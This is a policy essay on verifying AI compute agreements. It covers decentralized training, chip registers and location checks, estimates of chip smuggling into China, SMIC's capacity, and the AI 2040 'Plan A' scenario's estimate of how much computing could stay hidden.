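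Google trained its first Gemini model at more than one site, although Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distance between them are unclear. NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 km apart, each with roughly 1,500 chips. The two sites together ran at over 96 percent of the speed of a single site with the same number of chips. Equipment makers now sell products for this purpose as "scale-across" networking, which Google, Cisco and Marvell are all pursuing, according to Shilov (2026) in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

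These projects do little to hide training from an inspector. A site that draws a few hundred megawatts is still easy to see, and companies usually connect such sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables. But an auditor who examines one site may see only part of the training run, and will need records from the other sites to check the whole run.

### What happens to rules based on the size of a site

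*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Training across small sites makes the first condition less likely to hold.

Suppose a government requires owners to declare every site with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. A company that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at one site needs about 32,000 H100-equivalents and has to declare the site. If it used ten sites, it would need about 50,000 in total to train a model of the same quality, according to the formula above. Each site would have only 5,000, so the company would not have to declare any of them. The government could lower the limit to 5,000, but it would have to handle declarations from many more harmless data centers.

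It could also add up the chips that one company uses, wherever they are. Ansari compares splitting a run among several cloud providers to "structuring", in which criminals divide a large sum into deposits too small for a bank to report. Banks respond by adding together one customer's deposits. The European and American AI laws already take a similar approach. They count the operations in a whole training run, so a developer who uses ten sites has the same duties as one who uses a single site, though it is harder for anyone else to tell whether the developer has reported the run.

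*The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. This would work quite well against methods like DiLoCo, because every group must hold a whole copy of the model. Each copy of Covenant-72B needed about 1.15 terabytes, most of the memory of eight B200 chips. The limit would be less effective against Pluralis-8B's approach, in which no machine holds the whole model. The paper also considers asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic, but concludes that a capable adversary could probably defeat this.

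Ansari warns that frontier training could become hard to detect physically within a decade if these methods keep improving. He also cites a critic named Mueller, who makes the stronger objection that regulating AI computing would mean controlling all distributed computing. Mueller's claim goes too far for the runs that matter most today. Low-communication training reduces the traffic between sites, but the computation still has to be done somewhere, and so far the method has needed more of it to reach the same quality. In the example, the ten sites use 18,000 more chips than the single site and draw about 70 MW in total, compared with 45 MW for the single site.

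The company also has to get those chips from somewhere, however many buildings it uses. But 50,000 chips would have been only about 0.3 percent of the world's stock in late 2025.

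## Tracing chips and estimating what goes uncounted

A handful of factories make nearly all the world's AI chips, but thousands of buildings could house them, so several proposals track the chips from the factory onward. A UN brief on verifying frontier AI (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check. It distinguishes between methods that control where the hardware goes and methods that change the design of the chips.

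The first method comes down to another balance:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips located − chips known to be scrapped

A gap in this balance can reveal undeclared computing capacity, even if every building that houses it is too small to attract attention. A company that split a training run among ten small sites would still have 50,000 chips that a manufacturer had sold and nobody had declared. The gap does not show where the missing chips are or whether anyone is using them.

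Chips are also easier to count than plutonium in solution. Like fuel assemblies, they are separate items with serial numbers, so an auditor can count them without measurement error. The errors come from false paperwork, chips that fail, and factories that report to nobody.

### From the factory to the rack

No worldwide chip register exists yet. In most designs, the manufacturer would enter each chip when it leaves the factory, and the seller and buyer would both report every later transfer, so a false entry would require both to lie. Owners would also report where their chips are and when they scrap them. Manufacturers already have part of this information in their sales records, but they often sell to server makers and distributors, who then resell the chips.

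Someone then has to check that the chips are at their registered locations. One broker told reporters that a $120 million order for a Chinese company was so large that Nvidia sent staff to confirm the installation. Inspectors who only read labels are easy to fool. In testimony to the US Congress, Allen cites an investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other servers before an inspection. A secret key inside each chip would be harder to copy than a label. The inspector would send the chip a random number, and only the real chip could sign it correctly.

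The same exchange can show roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the random number over the internet and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so for a round trip of *t* milliseconds:

greatest possible distance in km ≈ 100 × *t*

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 km away and cannot be in Shanghai. The owner gains nothing by slowing the reply, because a delay makes the chip look farther away. But an owner who extracted the chip's key could answer from another machine, and a chip that doesn't answer may be hidden, broken or unplugged. Nvidia announced optional location software in December 2025, and American legislators have proposed requiring location checks for exported chips.

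Manufacturers could build much of this fairly soon, but it is not in general use. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a non-specialist's survey from 1 December, David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes that technical tools for verifying AI agreements are not ready to deploy. If governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to switch data centers off and use inspectors and satellites to check that the centers stayed off.

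### How many chips smugglers have moved

The best evidence on how many chips escape controls comes from US export rules, which have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

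Known allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for most of them. American prosecutors allege that several employees of the server maker Supermicro sold $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, or roughly 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a front company that passed servers on to China. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, though it alleges that most of the orders went there.

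The other large case closely resembles a failed chip balance. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own catalogue of the company's sites listed equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has shown that they went to China, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none did.

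The total ranges widely mainly because it is unclear how much smuggling goes undetected. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. The total is about 190,000 if investigators have detected 80 percent of all smuggling, and 1.5 million if they have detected 10 percent. Epoch AI's middle assumption is 25 percent, which it bases partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Secret nuclear plants pose the same problem, since the number of undiscovered plants can't be determined from the known cases.

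A second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese market by the chips each one handles. It gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. Some of the market evidence is quite direct. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, with an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but warned that the sellers' figures were patchy and probably unreliable.

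Sellers can advertise because selling these chips is legal inside China. If a treaty made unregistered chips illegal everywhere, the advertisements would probably disappear, along with much of the evidence. Trade records provide far less evidence. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, and at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million. At about $30,000 a chip, the shipments would have held fewer than 500 chips.

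Together, the smuggled chips could do about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, four times the computation used to train Grok 4. They belong to many buyers, so this figure measures the total capacity that went uncounted rather than what any one project could use.

### Chips sold before any register

Setting up a new register would also require finding the chips that manufacturers had already sold. Some have had several owners, and some are in scrapyards. Nobody knows exactly how many exist. Epoch AI put the global stock at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents when it opened its data center database in late 2025, while its smuggling study implies about 22 million by the end of that year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025, projected 18 million in 2025 and 40 million in 2026.

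The gap between 15 and 22 million is about twenty times as large as 1.5 percent of the higher figure. Different cut-off dates may explain part of it, but an auditor would still need a much better total before claiming to have located 98.5 percent of the world's chips. Factory records could provide one, at least for manufacturers willing to share them.

Rapid growth shrinks the share of chips that were sold before the register began. If the total stock doubles every year, they would make up at most an eighth of it after three years. But their number falls only as they fail or their owners retire them, and that number determines how large a training run they could still support.

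### Chips that a country makes itself

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* names large-scale smuggling and Huawei's work with SMIC as threats to American export controls. Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips, and SMIC, a Chinese company, manufactures them. CSIS expects that export controls can at best slow both threats.

The second threat is the closest parallel to Trombay. Suppliers could attach conditions to a reactor or its heavy water, but not to a plant that India had built for itself. Similarly, the United States can attach conditions to an Nvidia chip, but not to a chip that SMIC makes in China. Outsiders have no right to count what SMIC's factories produce, and better detection would not solve this problem because the factories are already public knowledge.

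Chinese policy has been moving the country towards its own chips. In January 2026 the US government began to allow exports of Nvidia's H200 case by case, and Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million, according to IFP, an American think tank. Lohn (2026) testified that by April the US commerce secretary had told the Senate that China had not yet bought any of the chips the new rules allowed. Lohn attributes this to a policy of promoting domestic suppliers even if this causes shortages. Canada faced a similar difficulty in 1960, when it believed that India would load CIRUS with Indian fuel if the terms for Canadian fuel were too strict.

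SemiAnalysis, a research company, conservatively estimates that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer is a disc of silicon that is cut into chips called dies. If SMIC used all of this capacity for Ascend AI chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. These are estimates of capacity, not output. SMIC also makes other products on the same kind of lines, and a die needs fast memory and packaging before it can work in an AI server.

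The chips are also weaker than American ones. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and considers Huawei's latest, the Ascend 950PR, inferior to Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Chinese developers long preferred to train on imported chips. Of 22 notable models that had come entirely from China by 2025, only two had used Chinese chips, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). But Huawei now fills whole data centers with its own chips, as at Horinger, and enough weaker chips can still complete a large training run.

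An outside body monitoring such a factory would face much the same problem as an inspector at a reprocessing plant. Inspectors could count the wafers going in fairly easily, but some of the dies on every wafer are defective, and only the factory knows how many. Suppose the wafers have room for a million dies a month, and the factory reports that 40 percent work when 45 percent do. It could hide 50,000 working dies a month, or 600,000 a year. If each chip used two dies and did half the work of an H100, the hidden dies would equal 150,000 H100s, nearly enough to repeat the Grok 4 run in 90 days.

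Inspectors would therefore need to watch the testing, see the rejected dies destroyed and follow the good ones through packaging. They would also have to watch the lines that make other products, since a factory could switch a line to AI chips between visits. Memory deliveries would be a useful cross-check. Manufacturers would object, because the share of dies that work is one of their most closely guarded figures.

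For a complete count, inspectors would also need to know about every chip factory, inside and outside China. Huawei is building its own, and SemiAnalysis reports that export controls do not cover all of them. Some chips sold as Chinese may be made abroad, since Chinese companies have used shell companies to order from foreign factories.

### What Plan A expects to find

*AI 2040*, a scenario that the American non-profit AI Futures Project released in July 2026, contains the most detailed attempt to estimate the remainder. In Plan A, the course it recommends, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and inspect each other's computing. The project does not present Plan A as a prediction, and five of the scenario's authors put the chance of it happening at between 3 and 15 percent.

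Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a summary by a Japanese consultancy, describes how the two governments find the chips in the scenario:

1. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare their large purchases and sales. Chip factories and other suppliers do the same.
2. Within a year, inspectors account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's computing, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents.
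3. About 1 percent of sales still can't be traced to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners had retired the chips. Half of this turns up in data centers that analysts identify from satellite images.
4. Both governments offer money and a legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward with the remaining 0.5 percent.

The figures in the second step imply a world stock of 280 million H100-equivalents, nearly 13 times the stock at the end of 2025. The size of this stock helps explain why the scenario's estimate of untracked chips is so low. Epoch AI thinks smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which would be only about 0.2 percent of the 280 million.

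The best-known figure from Plan A is slightly different. In the blog post *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026), a contributor to the scenario, writes that each country could locate at least 98.5 percent of the other's chips. The remaining 1.5 percent is a share of one country's chips, so it is not a direct measure of how much of the world's computing would be hidden.

The AI Futures Project also estimated how much China could divert by starting a year before the deal. Its 80 percent range runs from an optimistic 0.1 percent of the world's AI computing to 1.4 percent, with a middle estimate of about 0.5 percent. The project assumed that the United States would enforce the rules competently, and it counted a diversion as successful if Washington got no unambiguous evidence of it. American agencies might still have suspicions, as they did about India. In the post *Plan A*, Larsen (2026), the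 scenario's lead author, acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

The two percentages amount to similar numbers of chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1.5 percent of that is 30,000. The world total was 22 million, and 0.1 percent of that is 22,000. Both numbers are below the 32,000 needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

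### What the uncounted chips could train

The same calculation works for any stock and any uncounted share, at 4 × 10^14 operations per second per H100-equivalent:

hidden FLOP in 90 days = world stock × share uncounted × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6

| World stock in H100-equivalents | 0.1% uncounted | 0.5% uncounted | 1.5% uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million (Epoch AI, late 2025) | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^26 |
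| 22 million (implied by Epoch AI for the end of 2025) | 7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^27 |
| 40 million (AI 2027's forecast for 2026) | 1 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |
| 280 million (Plan A's scenario) | 9 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^28 |

The table is an illustration. It applies each percentage to the whole world, although Alexander's 1.5 percent refers to one country, and it assumes that a single project controls all the missing chips and can use them together. In reality, many would be broken or scattered among unconnected owners.

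Even so, it shows how demanding a complete count would be. With 15 million H100-equivalents in the world, a hidden project with 0.1 percent of them could exceed the European threshold but not the American one. With 40 million, the same share could exceed both. As the world's stock of chips grows, a government that wants to rule out a hidden run of a fixed size has to account for a larger share of it every year.

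### Whether a small remainder is tolerable

Plan A tolerates some hidden computing on the expectation that declared projects will stay far ahead. One branch of the scenario gives a covert project about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of a world total of 200 million. About half of that total goes to AI research, so the hidden project has about 0.5% of the research computing. Alexander reports the team's calculation that the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Inspectors, informants and intelligence services would have that long to find it.

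Algorithms are the weak point, because better training methods let a project reach the same result with fewer operations. Plan A would make almost all AI research public so that outsiders can check it for safety, but a hidden project could read it too. To limit this, the plan would steer declared companies away from new algorithms and towards progress through more computing, which a covert project can't copy. Critics reply that someone, perhaps a small laboratory, might still find a much more efficient learning algorithm, and that modest hardware might then be enough.

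A rough formula shows how much depends on the rate of improvement:

years to match an earlier run = ln(operations it took ÷ operations the hidden chips can do) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

Suppose a hidden cluster gets no new chips and can do 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, a tenth of the compute used to train Grok 4. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the cluster could train a model as good as Grok 4 after about two years. If regulation slows the gain to 1.5 times a year, it would take nearly six years.

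By then, declared projects would presumably have much better models. Whether that makes the hidden one harmless depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If the aim is to keep a rival from overtaking everyone else, the ratio between hidden and declared computing matters most, and a remainder of 0.5 percent looks manageable. If the aim is to keep anyone from building a model above a certain level of ability, the hidden project's lag is no safeguard, because it could still reach that level later. Alexander concedes that once developers can train dangerous AI on an ordinary university's hardware, agreements that do not depend on trust "become impossible".

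The argument from ratios also weakens when declared projects stop. Plan A includes a pause in 2035, during which a covert project could keep working. Team members see a roughly 10 to 20 percent chance that a hidden project would overtake the declared ones, or reach the level of top human experts unnoticed before 2040. They worry more that the deal will collapse, which they think has about an even chance of happening within ten years. Those odds are high for a plan that assumes good judgement in Washington, though they expect an unregulated race to go worse.

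The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes stricter rules. Its 2025 draft treaty would put every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring and ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers and cost about half a million dollars. They would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while about 320 could reach it in 90 days, so the monitoring threshold leaves a wide margin.

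Those 320 chips would be 0.0015 percent of a stock of 22 million, and no chip register is likely to be that complete. Even the 56 chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities and research institutes would be enough for three clusters above the limit. MIRI's treaty therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient, and relies on intelligence and inspections at suspicious sites. It would protect better than Plan A against a slow hidden project, but it would put far more laboratories and small companies under supervision. Many governments would also find its controls on research harder to accept than controls on hardware.

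### Informants and intelligence services

A gap in the chip balance means that chips may be missing, and someone who worked on the project could tell investigators where they are. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on whether companies could automate AI research in secret, lists common objections to the idea that they could. One is that a leak becomes more likely as more people know the secret and as the secret becomes more important. Another is that foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out anyway.

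If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of talking in a given year, then:

chance that at least one talks = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person has a 1 percent chance of leaking in a year, a project with 100 people has a 63 percent chance of a leak that year, and one with ten people has a chance of about 10 percent. AI systems that take over research and engineering would reduce *n*, the number of people. People's decisions are also not independent, since colleagues who believe in a project, or fear the same police, may all keep quiet, as the Indian scientists largely did before 1974. Someone may also talk and not be believed, like the Japanese diplomat who told Washington in 1972 that India had decided on a test.

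Brokers, shippers and server technicians involved in chip smuggling are another group of potential informants. They know where hardware went, even if they don't know what it is for. Epoch AI points out that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because one arrest can expose years of earlier deals. Plan A's amnesty would give these people a reason to come forward. It would have less effect on officials who had diverted chips on their own government's orders, since that government could still punish them.
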